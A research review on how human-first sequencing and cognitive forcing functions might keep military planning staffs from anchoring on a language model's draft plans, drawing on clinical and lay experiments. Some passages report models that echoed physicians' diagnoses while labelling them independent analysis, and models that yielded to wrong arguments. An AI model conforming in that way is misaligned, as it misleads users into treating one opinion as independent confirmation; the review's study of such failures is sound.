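# Human-first sequencing and cognitive forcing functions against anchoring on AI advice in military planning

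## How a military staff plans, and how a model's draft can anchor it

Under human-first sequencing, people who take advice from an AI system record their own answer before they see the system's. A cognitive forcing function is a step, such as a waiting period or a requirement to give written reasons, imposed at the moment of decision to interrupt quick acceptance and prompt analysis. Both could help protect military staffs that use a large language model to draft plans. The model can produce a complete-looking plan in minutes, before any officer has worked through the problem, and the staff may then spend its time adjusting the draft instead of judging it. This happens more easily at some stages of planning than at others, and whether it is a fault depends on how good the draft is.

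### The seven steps

The US Army plans with the military decision-making process (MDMP), a seven-step method for turning a mission into an order. Kuczynski's *Military Decision-Making Process* (2023) refers staffs to Field Manual 5-0 of May 2022 for the doctrine. The U.S. Army's *Staff Processes in LSCO Part III* (2026), on large-scale combat operations, still treats the MDMP as the primary planning process for division staffs. The same seven steps appear on the cover of the U.S. Army's 1997 manual, *Staff Organization and Operations*. The U.S. Army's *Staff Reference Guide Volume I* (2020) sets out who produces what.

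The process opens with *receipt of mission*, when the headquarters above sends an order or a warning of one. Staff sections collect the order, maps and their running estimates, which are each section's current facts and assumptions about its own field. The commander gives brief initial guidance, the chief of staff or executive officer draws up a timeline, and the headquarters sends subordinate units a first warning order so they can start preparing. At this stage, staff will mostly use a model to summarize the incoming order. This is useful and fairly safe, but an officer who reads only the summary cannot tell what it omits.

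*Mission analysis* has seventeen substeps in the U.S. Army guide. The intelligence section describes the terrain, the weather and what the enemy is likely to do. The other sections search the order from higher headquarters for specified tasks (written in it) and implied ones (unwritten but necessary), and they list constraints, facts and assumptions. A senior planner, often the operations officer or executive officer, drafts the mission statement, and the staff proposes a problem statement describing what stands between the commander and the desired end state. The staff briefs the commander, who approves or changes this work and then issues an intent and planning guidance, which may name options to examine and rule out others.

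A model can draft nearly every one of those products, and the problem statement deserves the most care. The U.S. Army warns that how a staff formulates a problem leads to particular solutions, and that an unstated assumption can be more dangerous than a stated one that turns out to be false. If a model drafts the problem statement, the staff could develop its own options in the next step, without seeing any from a model, and still be relying on the model's framing of the problem. A human-first rule therefore needs to start with the problem statement, before the staff develops options.

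The next step is *COA development*. A course of action (COA) is one broad way of accomplishing a mission, developed enough to compare with others. Planners sketch the terrain and the enemy, estimate the relative strength of the two sides, choose the decisive operation and the ones that support it, allot forces, and write a statement for each COA. They also screen each COA for feasibility and a few other qualities. A model's draft can displace the most thinking at this step, since a single request returns a finished COA statement, or three of them with reasons.

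In *COA analysis*, the staff wargames each COA against the enemy's likely reactions and records in a table what each unit does and when. In *COA comparison*, the staff compares the COAs, often in a decision matrix. The staff proposed the criteria for that matrix during mission analysis, and the commander approved them then, because, according to the U.S. Army, setting criteria early helps remove a source of bias. This is similar to human-first sequencing, except that people settle the criteria first rather than the answer. At *COA approval*, the staff recommends a COA and the commander makes the choice.

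The staff can use a model at any of these points, to play the enemy, fill in scores or write the recommendation. The commander may then be unable to tell which parts of the briefing a model first drafted. A 2018 essay from NDU Press, the publisher of the US National Defense University, argues that the commander alone should be responsible for the decision and must therefore be deeply involved in each step. A commander who is involved in this way is more likely to notice which parts came from a model.

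In the last step, *orders production, dissemination and transition*, the staff turns the chosen COA into a full order and hands it to the people who will carry it out. A model's draft of the order can contain mistakes, but it comes too late to anchor the choice of COA. Human staffs also miss details. Pitts (2025), in *Planning*, recalls an airborne infantry battalion in Hohenfels, Germany, that was finishing its rehearsal for a night attack in which four companies would follow the same route. Nobody had settled the order of march into the objective until a company commander asked about it.

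Even without a model, a staff may not weigh several real options. In *Risk-Decision Methodology*, Brender (2025), who has taught the military decision-making process (MDMP), describes staffs used to producing one directed course of action and two throwaways. Scott (2024), in *Building a Unit Planning Standard Operating Procedure (PSOP)*, writes that many battalion planners are young and inexperienced, and that a primary planner typically produces a plan centered on movement and maneuver. These are trainers' impressions, with no counts behind them, but they suggest that the alternative to a model's draft will often be a human draft that also came early and met little challenge. The model's draft may help an inexperienced staff by covering supply or artillery that a lone planner would have neglected, but such a staff is also less able to see what is wrong with the draft.

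### A third of the time

The headquarters has to do all this quickly. Under the one-third/two-thirds rule, it keeps at most a third of the time between receiving a mission and executing it, and leaves the rest to subordinate units for their own planning and preparation. With 24 hours available, a brigade has 8 hours to issue its order and its battalions have 16. If a battalion follows the same rule, it keeps about 5 hours 20 minutes and leaves its companies 10 hours 40 minutes. The U.S. Army also suggests setting aside a quarter of the time before dividing the rest, which would cut the brigade's share to 6 hours.

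Much of the appeal of a fast draft comes from this rule, because the battalions gain every hour that the brigade saves. Any procedure that makes the staff think first uses some of the same 8 hours. According to *Military Decisionmaking Process*, an older Army handbook, units with very little planning time often omit steps. The U.S. Army guide also lets a commander under severe time pressure order the staff to develop a single COA, and a model's draft could easily become that COA.

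### When moving toward advice is a mistake

Anchoring occurs when a value or proposal seen early influences a later judgment more than its information justifies. A planner who changes an estimate only because a number was on the screen is anchored, while one who changes it because the model's answer mentioned a damaged bridge has learned something relevant.

Researchers can measure the movement with a ratio called weight of advice, the share of the distance from a person's first answer to the advice that the final answer covers:

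weight of advice = (final answer − first answer) / (advice − first answer)

Suppose a planner first estimates that a river crossing will take 10 hours, sees the model's estimate of 20 hours, and settles on 15. The weight given to the advice is (15 − 10) / (20 − 10) = 0.5. A weight of 0 means the planner ignored the advice, and a weight of 1 means the planner adopted it fully. If the advice equals the first estimate, the denominator is zero and the weight is undefined.

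A weight of 0.5 is not in itself evidence of anchoring. If the crossing in fact takes 18 hours, the planner's error fell from 8 hours to 3. If it takes 9, the error rose from 1 hour to 6. Before the event, the right weight depends on how reliable each party is. Suppose that the planner's errors and the model's are independent and that neither tends high or low. The weight that gives the smallest expected squared error is then

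best weight = planner's error variance / (planner's error variance + model's error variance)

where the variance is the average squared error. A planner who typically misses by 4 hours, with advice from a model that typically misses by 2, should give that advice a weight of 16 / (16 + 4) = 0.8, so stopping halfway is too timid. Swap the two error sizes and the best weight is 0.2. Halfway is now much too far, and anchoring is one possible explanation of the excess.

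Staffs will rarely know these figures, and independence is doubtful when the planner and the model draw on the same published planning factors. The formula still shows that, in principle, moving a long way toward good advice is not an error. A procedure that only makes people move less may therefore leave them with worse plans.

Measuring how far a model's draft moved a planner requires a record of the planner's answer before seeing it. Without the planner's first estimate of 10, the final 15 could be a large concession to the model's 20, a small one, or what the planner thought all along. Asking afterwards doesn't solve this, because the planner has already seen the 20. When the model's draft comes first, researchers can still detect anchoring across groups by showing some people a high figure and others a low one or none, but they cannot measure it for one planner on one mission.

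### Right and wrong reliance

For questions with a right answer, researchers more often sort outcomes into categories than measure distances between answers. Overreliance is accepting wrong AI advice, and underreliance is rejecting AI advice that is right and better than one's own answer. The person's first answer and the advice can each be right or wrong, which gives four cases.

| First answer | Advice | Person keeps the first answer | Person takes the advice |
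|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | Right, with no visible reliance | Right, with no visible reliance |
| Right | Wrong | Justified self-reliance | Overreliance |
| Wrong | Right | Underreliance | Justified reliance on the advice |
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong, but not because of the advice | Overreliance, though its effect may be invisible |

von Felten, Schöning and colleagues (2025), in *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI*, applied a scheme of this kind, which Schemmer and colleagues had devised, in an online experiment. Their 46 participants judged whether fictitious patients had a cold, influenza or dengue, saw an AI tool's advice, and could then revise. Two ratios summarize such data. Relative self-reliance covers the cases with a right first answer and wrong advice, and is the share in which the person held firm. Relative AI reliance covers the cases with a wrong first answer and right advice,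 and is the share in which the person switched. Ideally both equal 1. People who ignored the tool altogether would score 1 on self-reliance and 0 on AI reliance, which is why a fall in overreliance alone is weak evidence that a procedure works.

When a person's first answer matches the advice, as von Felten and colleagues point out, nobody can tell whether the person relied on the advice or simply held the same view. Cases in which the first answer and the advice are both wrong are also hard to classify. The Schemmer scheme leaves them out, while an older convention counts them as overreliance if the final answer is also wrong. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 studies and found that about ten used each approach, so two published rates of overreliance may count different things. This matters for staffs because a staff's own COA and the model's may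 well both be flawed, in different ways. If the staff then drops its own COA for the model's, it has moved toward the advice, but neither of the two ratios counts the move.

The numbers also come mostly from people unlike staff officers. In the review by Raees and Papangelis, 20 of the 22 studies relied on lay people or crowd workers, and nearly half used tasks unrelated to the participants' expertise. The measured rates may therefore not hold in a headquarters, although the definitions apply there without difficulty.

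Twenty of the 22 studies recorded a first answer, but a first answer is not always independent of the tool. In the disease experiment, von Felten and colleagues observed that repeated use of the tool could influence the diagnoses people gave before seeing its advice. Officers who work with one model for months might likewise start to write plans like the model's, even before seeing its draft. This is a conjecture about planners, since the observation comes from a small group of lay people doing a single task.

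Neither the ratio nor the table applies directly to a whole plan. An attack in the north and a defense in depth are not points on a scale, so researchers can't measure how far the final plan moved from one toward the other. There is also seldom a known right answer, because several COAs may be workable and the commander tries only one. Researchers can still measure parts of a plan. Weight of advice applies to quantities such as hours, fuel and the number of companies at the decisive point, and a list of tasks can be checked for whether it includes an essential one.

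Researchers could also count how many elements of the model's draft remain in the final plan, if they have the staff's earlier plan to show which elements the staff would have chosen anyway. But this count could make a staff look independent because it corrected a dozen details in the draft, even if it never questioned where the main attack should go.

### Where the countermeasures act

In human-first sequencing, the staff records its own answer before seeing the model's. Cognitive forcing functions withhold the model's answer while people think, for example by delaying it or showing it only on request. An unranked option set presents several options without recommending or ranking them, so that none starts as the favorite. With a weighted decision matrix, the staff scores each option on several criteria, multiplies the scores by weights and adds them up before naming a winner. A parallel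 cell plans the same mission separately without access to the model, so the commander has at least one plan that did not start from the model's draft.

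## Deciding first and seeing the model's answer second

Human-first sequencing needs no special software, but its effects have varied considerably between experiments. Lay people who answered first were less often misled by wrong advice. Veterinary radiologists who answered first followed advice less, whether it was right or wrong. In a trial with 70 physicians and a language model, those who answered first did slightly worse on the decisions that matter most than those who saw the model's answer at the start.

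### What a recorded first answer does

Planners who answer before seeing the model's estimate keep information that the estimate would otherwise displace, and in a group that loss can be large even when everyone behaves sensibly. In the river crossing example, planners typically miss by 4 hours and the model by 2. Suppose five planners with independent errors all see the model's estimate before reporting, and each gives it a weight of 0.8, which is best for one person. The average of their reports is still four-fifths the model's number, and it typically misses by about 1.6 hours. If the planners record their own estimates first, the chief of staff can average those, which cuts their typical miss to about 1.8 hours, and then give the model a weight of only 0.44. The combined estimate typically misses by 1.3 hours. The first method does worse because it in effect counts the model's number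 five times. The real gain from recording estimates first would be smaller, since officers who learned from the same schools and planning tables tend to make the same mistakes.

Having the staff decide first also shows where it disagrees with the model. If the staff puts the main effort in the north and the model puts it in the south, the commander can ask why. Had the staff started from the model's draft, it might never have proposed the north.

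The drawback of deciding first is that people can become committed to their decision. Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022), in *Who Goes First?*, point to several known reasons why people find it hard to reverse a decision, including sunk costs and the habit of looking for evidence that confirms what they already think. They also cite a finding that people who reverse a decision regret it more afterwards, even when the reversal improved the result. *Annie, Are You Okay?* (2026) reviews research showing that people often discount advice more heavily the further it is from their first judgment, although clinicians in one study moved toward an algorithm's estimates despite strong initial disagreement. If planners behave like most people, they will discount the model's draft most when it proposes something they had not considered, which is when it could help them most. Commitment may be stronger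 in a headquarters than in the experiments, because an officer who has already briefed a COA to colleagues has more to lose by dropping it than someone who typed a number into a web form, but none of the studies below tested this.

Researchers can't measure the effect of answering first from studies in which every participant answers before seeing the advice, such as *More Isn't Always Better* (2026). They need to vary the order so that some participants see the advice first.

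### Order experiments before language models

Green and Chen (2019), in *The Principles and Limits of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making*, had lay people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, predict risks with the help of a statistical model. Participants assessed loan applicants in one task, and in the other predicted whether defendants awaiting trial would miss their court date or be arrested again if released. The model for defendants used five features, such as age and number of prior arrests, and was built from the records of 47,141 people whom courts had released. In one of several conditions, participants made a prediction, saw the model's, and then made a second prediction.

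That condition gave the most accurate predictions, ahead of showing people the model's estimate first or not at all, according to a later summary in *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (Agudo, Liberal and colleagues, 2024). Fogliato and colleagues describe the gain as marginal and mention a similar experiment, by Fogliato and two other researchers, that detected neither anchoring nor any difference in performance. The forecasts were percentages, so the advice doesn't divide neatly into right and wrong. But Green and Chen found that people didn't adjust their reliance to the model's performance in any of the conditions. Answering first seems to have raised average accuracy a little without making people better at telling good estimates from bad ones.

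Agudo and colleagues based their study on RisCanvi, a system that prison officials in Catalonia use to rate the risk that an inmate will reoffend. After seeing the rating, the official presses one button to confirm it or another to modify it, without ever stating their own judgment. Officials reportedly disagree with the system in only 3.2% of cases, although fewer than two in ten of the inmates it rates as high risk go on to reoffend. A military officer told to correct a model's draft works in much the same way.

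In their first experiment, 150 people in Spain read seven witness statements for each of three criminal cases and judged whether the defendants were guilty. One group saw a fictitious AI system's assessment, confirmed or modified it, and then gave a judgment. The other group gave a judgment before seeing the assessment. The AI was right in the first two cases and wrong in the third, where it contradicted the statements. The wrong assessment made people's judgments less accurate, particularly when they saw it before judging. Buçinca and colleagues had reported an effect in the same direction for an "update" condition in their study of forcing functions.

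This result is about wrong advice, and the experiment was poorly suited to detecting whether judging first makes people do worse when the advice is right. In the first two cases, the statements already pointed clearly to one verdict, so people had little need of the AI to get them right. The result also calls for caution because the people who judged first had not yet seen any advice when they gave that judgment, so it could not have misled them. It would be more useful for a staff to know what people do once they have both their own answer and the model's.

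Fogliato and colleagues studied that question with experts. Nineteen veterinary radiologists at the pet-care company Mars each examined 40 X-rays of dogs and decided which of 33 possible findings were present. An AI tool gave a likelihood for each finding and flagged those at 60% or more. Eleven radiologists used a one-step workflow, in which they saw the flags together with the image. The other eight used a two-step workflow, in which they recorded provisional diagnoses before seeing the flags and could then revise them.

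The radiologists' final diagnoses matched the AI on 91% of findings in the one-step workflow and 89% in the two-step workflow. These overall rates understate the difference, because most findings were absent from most images and everybody agreed on that. When the AI flagged a finding, radiologists marked it as present 71% of the time in the one-step workflow and 65% in the two-step one. The clearest sign of anchoring came from findings close to the 60% threshold, where the AI's confidence was nearly the same on either side and only the flag differed. In the one-step workflow, radiologists marked 20% of findings just below the threshold as present and 48% of those just above it. In the two-step workflow, they marked 25% and 40%, so the flag seems to have had about half the effect.

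The researchers then took the findings on which radiologists usually agree, where the correct answer is most reliable, and separated the cases the AI got right from those it got wrong.

| Accuracy of radiologists | AI was right | AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| One-step: AI shown with the image | 96% | 62% |
| Two-step: own diagnosis first | 94% | 66% |

Deciding first reduced agreement with the AI by 4 points when it was wrong and by 2 points when it was right. At those rates, the two workflows would be equally accurate with an AI that is right two-thirds of the time, and the one-step workflow would be more accurate with a better AI. (If p is the share of right advice, the one-step workflow's advantage is 2p − 4(1 − p) points, which is zero at p = 2/3.) The threshold is only a rough illustration, because the figures have standard errors of up to 4 points and radiologists would presumably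 follow a worse tool less often. The AI in the study was right on 94% of all findings, and overall accuracy was 91% in the one-step workflow and 90% in the two-step workflow.

The two-step radiologists changed only 70 of their 10,560 provisional diagnoses. Recording a first answer exposed their disagreements with the AI, but they changed only about 5% of the diagnoses in dispute. They were also less inclined to ask for help. When radiologists marked a critical finding that the AI had not flagged, the two-step group wanted a colleague's opinion in 9% of cases, compared with 22% for the one-step group. These rates are uncertain because there were so few radiologists, but they suggest that a headquarters using human-first sequencing needs someone whose job is to follow up disagreements between staff and the model.

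Anchoring was weaker on findings that need immediate care. Radiologists marked 67% of flagged critical findings in the one-step workflow and 65% in the two-step workflow. For non-critical findings, the rates were 76% and 65%. The researchers added this analysis after seeing the results. If planners are similar, they would think hard about where the main attack goes even with a model's draft in front of them, but accept its road timings and order of march without much thought, although the battalion at Hohenfels found that an order of march can matter a great deal.

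The extra step did not measurably lengthen the work, since both groups averaged about 190 seconds per image. But radiologists in the two-step group agreed less that the AI had made them faster, averaging 2.5 on a seven-point scale, against 4.2 in the one-step group. They also found the AI useful for fewer images, 17% against 36%. Some of this is expected, because advice that arrives after the work is finished can help less.

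### A trial with 70 physicians and a language model

The tools in those experiments returned a flag, a percentage or a verdict. A language model gives reasons and can answer questions, so it is closer to what a military staff would use. Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026) compared the two orders in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, using a version of GPT-4 with a long custom prompt. Between December 2024 and January 2025 they enrolled 71 US physicians, almost all in internal medicine, and later excluded one who had seen the cases before. The remaining 70 included 39 who were still in training and 31 senior physicians.

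Each physician had an hour to work through up to six written cases drawn from real patients. For each case, they listed three possible diagnoses with the evidence for and against each, chose a final diagnosis and proposed up to three next steps. Other physicians graded the answers on a 19-point scale without knowing which tools each physician had used.

In the AI-first arm, the physician pasted the case into the system and could use the model from the start. In the AI-second arm, the physician first answered with ordinary resources such as PubMed or Google, then pasted in the case and those answers. The model returned its own analysis and a table comparing the two sets of diagnoses, with criticisms of each. The physician then had to keep or revise the original answers. Physicians in the AI-first arm could ask for such a comparison but did not have to, so the arms differed in slightly more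 than order.

| | AI first | AI second |
|---|---|---|
| Physicians | 27 | 43 |
| Completed cases | 108 | 146 |
| Overall score | 85% | 82% (75% before seeing the AI) |
| Average time per case | 631 seconds | 688 seconds |
| Physicians who broke the procedure | 0 | 6 |
| Enjoyed working with the tool | 96% | 98% |
| Would use it in their daily job | 96% | 95% |

Physicians did better with AI in either order than with conventional resources. The study had no separate group without AI, so the 75% for conventional resources comes from the first answers in the AI-second arm. The rise from 75% to 82% therefore compares the same physicians before and after they saw the AI's answer, while the gap between 75% and 85% compares physicians in different arms.

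The overall difference between the two orders was 3 points in favor of AI first and was not statistically significant. This does not establish that order makes no difference, because the trial could easily have missed a difference of 5 points, which would matter to a hospital or a headquarters. Everett and colleagues had planned the trial to detect a gap of 10 points, and the 95% confidence interval ran from 1.7 points in favor of AI second to 7.6 in favor of AI first. The arms were also unequal, because the researchers randomized whole sessions of up to five people instead of individuals.

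On the final diagnosis and the next steps, which the researchers call clinically actionable decisions, the AI-first arm scored 8.9 points higher (confidence interval 1.1 to 16). The two arms set out the evidence almost equally well. The actionable decisions are the closest thing in the trial to choosing a COA, so this result counts against human-first sequencing. However, it is one of several secondary results in a self-described exploratory trial, and it needs to be replicated before anyone changes a procedure because of it. *Large Language Models in Clinical Trial Recruitment* summarizes a meta-analysis of 52 health care studies, which found that clinicians did better when they considered the AI's output alongside their own assessment than when either the clinician or the AI handed over to the other. This is some further evidence against human-first sequencing, but it bears only loosely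 on who should answer first because a hand-off can run in either direction.

One plausible reason for the AI-first result is that the model alone scored about as well on these cases as the physicians did with its help. When advice is that good, anything that discourages people from using it is likely to lower their scores. The trial did not report physicians' responses to correct and incorrect advice separately, so it cannot show whether answering first reduced overreliance, as it is meant to.

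Physicians in the AI-second arm revised their answers much more readily than the radiologists had. On the actionable decisions, their scores rose in 52 cases after they read the model's analysis and fell in 12. Fourteen of them wrote nothing to the model beyond the required input, yet all fourteen changed something. A list of diagnoses with evidence leaves more to change than a yes or no. The model's written criticism may also have persuaded people where a bare flag would not, and the system required them to make a decision about their first answer. The trial did not separate these explanations, but it suggests that people's commitment to a first answer depends partly on how the advice is presented. A model's draft plan, with reasons and a comparison, is more like the advice the physicians received than the advice the radiologists received.

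The 12 cases in which scores fell can be identified only because the physicians recorded their own answers before seeing the model's. The model probably made some answers worse in the AI-first arm too, but nobody can count them without earlier answers for comparison.

Answering first added little time. The AI-second arm took 57 seconds longer per case, about 9%, and the difference was not significant. When the researchers excluded the six physicians who had not followed instructions, the arm's average rose to 723 seconds, and the gap grew to 92 seconds, about 15%, and became significant. The larger gap is the better estimate of the time the full procedure adds. The percentage does not apply to a military staff, because each physician had to write some answer anyway and a written case took only ten or twelve minutes. A staff's first answer may be a COA that several officers need hours to develop,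 and whether there is time for that depends on the mission.

All six physicians who didn't follow the procedure were in the AI-second arm, where they made up 14% of participants. Some pasted in the case without their own answers, and others failed to start a fresh conversation for each case. The AI-second procedure was longer and offered more chances to leave something out, so these errors don't prove that physicians resisted going first. The participants were paid volunteers, and a facilitator had demonstrated the procedure and was available throughout the session. A tired planning staff with nobody watching would probably skip more steps.

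Acceptance was nearly identical in the two arms, unlike among the radiologists. Physicians who volunteer for a study of AI are likely to view it favorably, and each of them experienced only one order. Their responses show that they were happy to answer first, but not that they would choose to if they could see the model's analysis immediately.

### The model's answer can follow the human's

Human-first sequencing helps protect people from anchoring on the model's answer, but in the trial it also exposed the model to the physicians' answers. The model was prompted to analyze each case independently before considering what the physician had written, but the facilitator noticed that the model did not seem to be doing so. Everett and colleagues then drew 29 cases from each arm, with the same mix of vignettes, and checked how often the model's supposedly independent analysis contained all three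 diagnoses a physician had first proposed.

In the AI-first arm, the model had not received any physician's answers, so overlap there shows how often the two would agree anyway. The overlap was complete in 3% of cases (one of 29) in that arm and 48% in the AI-second arm. For recommended next steps, the figures were 24% and 52%. The check was chosen after the trial, the sample was small, and another language model judged which phrases meant the same thing, but a rise from one case to fourteen is hard to explain by chance.

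A physician who gets back their own three diagnoses, reworded by the model and labeled an independent analysis, will naturally take this as confirmation. A commander who hears that the staff and the model both favor the northern route could do the same. But if the model had the staff's sketch when it drafted its plan, the commander has something closer to one opinion than two, because the errors of the staff and the model are no longer independent.

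The overlap also weakens the trial as a test of human-first sequencing. Physicians in the AI-second arm received a second opinion that leaned toward their own, so it was less likely to contain something they had missed. This may account for part of the 8.9 points. No arm had the physician and the model answer independently of each other.

Lopez, Everett and colleagues (2026), in *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations*, tested 21 configurations of eight models on 61 published cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, using simulated clinicians. Each model analyzed a case alone, then with an expert's reasoning attached, and then with misleading reasoning that left out the correct diagnosis. On average, expert input raised the share of analyses containing the correct diagnosis by 20.4 percentage points, and misleading input lowered it by 5.4 points. Some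 of the gain was copying, since the expert's list included the correct diagnosis.

Individual models varied widely around the average. GPT-4o lost 29.8 points to misleading input, while Gemini 3 Pro lost essentially nothing. Within the GPT-5 family, the versions that reasoned more before answering lost less. Everett's trial used a model of the GPT-4 generation, so its 48% figure may overstate the problem for newer models. With little effort, a headquarters could measure how much a staff's draft affects its own model's plans by giving the model the same mission several times with and without the draft and comparing the results.

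Lopez and colleagues also had the simulated clinicians argue with the models. GPT-4o changed its answer in 100% of cases when it was wrong and the clinician was right, and in 97% when it was right and the clinician was wrong. For the reasoning versions of GPT-5, the figures were 26% to 28% and 6% to 7%. An officer who talks a model like GPT-4o out of its plan has therefore learned very little about whether the plan was wrong. A model like the reasoning versions of GPT-5 usually keeps its answer when the argument against it is bad, but it also keeps most of its mistakes when the argument is correct.

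Some remedies helped. When the input began with the clinician saying they were not confident in their reasoning, the three models tested this way recovered most of what they had lost to misleading input and kept the benefit of expert input. Running each case 20 times and keeping only recommendations that appeared in more than half of the runs cut the repetition of harmful suggestions by 58% to 84%, depending on severity, but also removed some helpful ones. For models that conform easily, the researchers advise clinicians to get the model's own analysis before entering any of their own reasoning.

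That advice is compatible with human-first sequencing, although it sounds like the opposite. The model can write its draft before it receives anything from the staff, and the staff can record their own draft before they open the model's.

In a headquarters, one officer could give the model the order from higher headquarters and the same maps and intelligence that the staff receives, then save the result unread. Meanwhile, the staff would write its problem statement and at least an outline of its courses of action. Somebody would open the model's draft only after the staff had finished, and a new session with the model could then compare the two. The model's drafting adds no delay because it happens while the staff is working.

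Telling the model to ignore the staff's work is not enough, since Everett's prompt included such an instruction and it was insufficient. The model must not have access to the staff's work, which is hard to ensure if the software can search the headquarters' shared files or carries over earlier conversations. The officer who writes the request can also reveal the staff's thinking, for example by asking for a plan to envelop the enemy from the north. The staff and the model both need the commander's guidance, but if it already names the northern route, their agreement on that route is not evidence in its favor.

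This arrangement follows from the findings, but none of these experiments tried it, with physicians or with planners.

### What people have read before they answer

Answering first protects people from anchoring on AI advice only to the extent that they have a basis for their answer. *First Impressions* (Wang, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) reports a preregistered experiment in which 278 US adults rated four products, such as a camera and a dog leash, that a friend had supposedly asked them to buy. Participants rated each product three times on a five-point scale, first after reading the seller's description, then after reading either an AI summary of customer reviews or four of the reviews themselves, and finally after reading whichever of these they had not yet seen. The researchers wrote positive and negative versions of each summary, so that the summary and reviews sometimes conflicted.

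All participants recorded a first rating before seeing the AI summary, but the order in which they then saw the summary and the reviews still mattered. The summary moved attitudes toward the product by an estimated 0.9 points when it came before the reviews and 0.4 points when it came after. The reviews had about the same effect in either position and could overturn the impression left by the summary. Negative summaries had more effect than positive ones, especially when they came first.

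Shoppers with nothing at stake are very different from a brigade staff, and because the task had no right answer, a larger shift was not necessarily a mistake. But the experiment shows a gap in a rule that only requires a recorded first answer. The participants' first answers were based on a product description, which gave them little to weigh against the summary. The summary influenced them less when they had read the reviews. Officers who read a model's summary of the higher headquarters' order before writing their own problem statement would satisfy the rule, even though the model had already selected what they know. The rule should therefore also require them to read the order itself, or at least the parts that set the mission and its limits, before any summary of it.

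The participants also misjudged what had influenced them. The AI summary moved ratings more than the reviews did in 27% to 28% of cases, but participants ranked it as the more helpful of the two in only 15.6%. People who said they preferred human reviews, sometimes writing that they trusted people over AI, had often moved their ratings further toward the summary. Officers who say a model's draft did not shape their plan may be just as mistaken.

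## Delays, requests and prompts that make people think before accepting advice

Software or a procedure can require people to record their own answer before they see a model's advice. It can also make them wait for the advice, ask for it, work with an incomplete explanation, or name the advice's assumptions. In experiments, some of these steps helped people catch a model's mistakes, but people still missed many, and they may also have made less use of correct advice.

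### From diagnosis to decision support

The idea comes from medicine. Doctors who misdiagnose a patient often know enough to get the diagnosis right, but are misled by a bias or fit the findings together badly. One remedy is to teach doctors about such biases in advance. Another is to require a step while the doctor is deciding, such as completing a checklist, pausing before the diagnosis becomes final (a "diagnostic time-out"), or ruling out an alternative. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) cites studies in which required steps improved diagnostic accuracy more than teaching did.

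The researchers applied cognitive forcing functions to AI advice because explanations had not helped people notice faulty reasoning as much as designers had expected. Checking every explanation takes effort, and many people seem to treat the mere presence of one as a sign that the system is competent. The researchers hoped that forcing functions would move people from fast, automatic thinking (System 1) to slow, deliberate thinking (System 2). A language model's course of action (COA) statement usually comes with fluent reasons, so a staff could easily take those reasons as a sign of quality without checking them.

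### The 2021 experiment

Buçinca and colleagues recruited 260 US adults on Amazon Mechanical Turk. For each question, participants looked at a photograph of a meal and picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrate from a list of about ten. They then picked a replacement with less carbohydrate and a similar flavor from another list of about ten. The researchers analyzed the answers of 199 participants. Most of those they excluded had repeatedly chosen ingredients that were not on the plate.

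The researchers simulated the AI, which let them decide when it would be wrong. It identified the right ingredient in 75% of the meals. In the others, it missed the main source of carbohydrate and suggested replacing the second-largest source, which contained little carbohydrate. Each participant answered two blocks of 12 scored questions. Each block had a different screen design and included three wrong suggestions.

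One design had no AI. Two others, which the researchers call simple explainable AI, immediately showed the suggestion with estimates of how much carbohydrate each replacement would save and how similar it would taste. One of these also showed the AI's confidence when the AI was unsure. The three forcing designs used the same suggestions and explanations but didn't show them immediately. In the "wait" design, participants were first told for 30 seconds that the AI was processing the image. In "on demand", they saw the suggestion only if they clicked a button. In "update", which is human-first sequencing, they answered before seeing the suggestion and could then revise their answer.

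| How often people picked the right ingredient to replace | No AI | Simple explanations | Forcing functions |
|---|---|---|---|
| All questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| AI was right (calculated from the other rows) | about 40% | about 72% | about 67% |

When the AI was wrong, people given simple explanations accepted its error 64% of the time, compared with 48% for people given a forcing function. Correct answers to these questions were 8% with simple explanations and 27% with a forcing function. This is a large improvement, but people who had no AI got 49% of the same questions right, so forcing functions recovered a little less than half of the accuracy lost to the wrong advice.

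Overall performance did not improve, and the last row of the table suggests why. The paper does not report that row's figures, but the other two rows and the AI's overall accuracy imply that forcing lowered the share of correct answers by about 5 percentage points when the advice was right. Forcing raised it by 19 points when the advice was wrong, but the AI was right on three-quarters of the questions, so the two effects nearly cancelled. At these rates, forcing would raise average accuracy only if the AI were right less than about 79% of the time. For the radiologists who recorded their own diagnosis first, the same calculation gave a threshold of two-thirds. Both thresholds are rough, and the 5-point loss could be due to chance.

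The reduction in overreliance also applies to only half of the task. When the AI was wrong, cognitive forcing raised the share of completely correct answers, including the best replacement, from 3% to 9%. Acceptance of the AI's full suggestion fell only from 30% to 26%, a change that was not statistically significant.

The three forcing designs did not differ significantly from one another on any measure. This is weak evidence that they work equally well, because the experiment tested nine designs, including three that were not reported, and fewer than 50 people on average used each one. A headquarters can't tell from this experiment whether its officers should wait for the AI's advice, request it, or give their own answer before seeing it.

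These were also lay people answering questions that took about half a minute each. Experts can draw on more knowledge to resist a wrong suggestion, but it can still mislead them. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions from a supposed AI product. Very experienced radiologists rated 82% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 46% when it was wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 80% and 20% correctly. Experienced planners probably also resist a bad draft better than junior ones, but a rule that exempted them would still leave many errors in place.

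### Whether people dislike the extra step

Buçinca and colleagues report a trade-off in which people gave the least favorable ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance the most. The average ratings support a weaker conclusion, but other researchers often repeat the claim, and a commander might take it to mean that a staff will resent any forcing function that works.

| Average rating, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree) | No AI | Simple explanations | Forcing functions |
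|---|---|---|---|
| "I trust this AI's suggestions" | n/a | 3.91 | 3.72 |
| "I would like to use this system frequently" | 3.13 | 3.78 | 3.62 |
| "I found this task difficult" | 3.66 | 2.86 | 2.84 |
| "The system was complex" | 3.19 | 2.64 | 2.95 |

People trusted and liked the forcing designs slightly less than the simple ones, but neither difference was statistically significant, and they found the task no harder. The only significant difference was that they rated the forcing designs as more complex, though the average rating was still just below the middle of the scale. People also preferred a forcing function to having no AI, which suggests that a staff would accept an imposed step more readily than a ban on the model.

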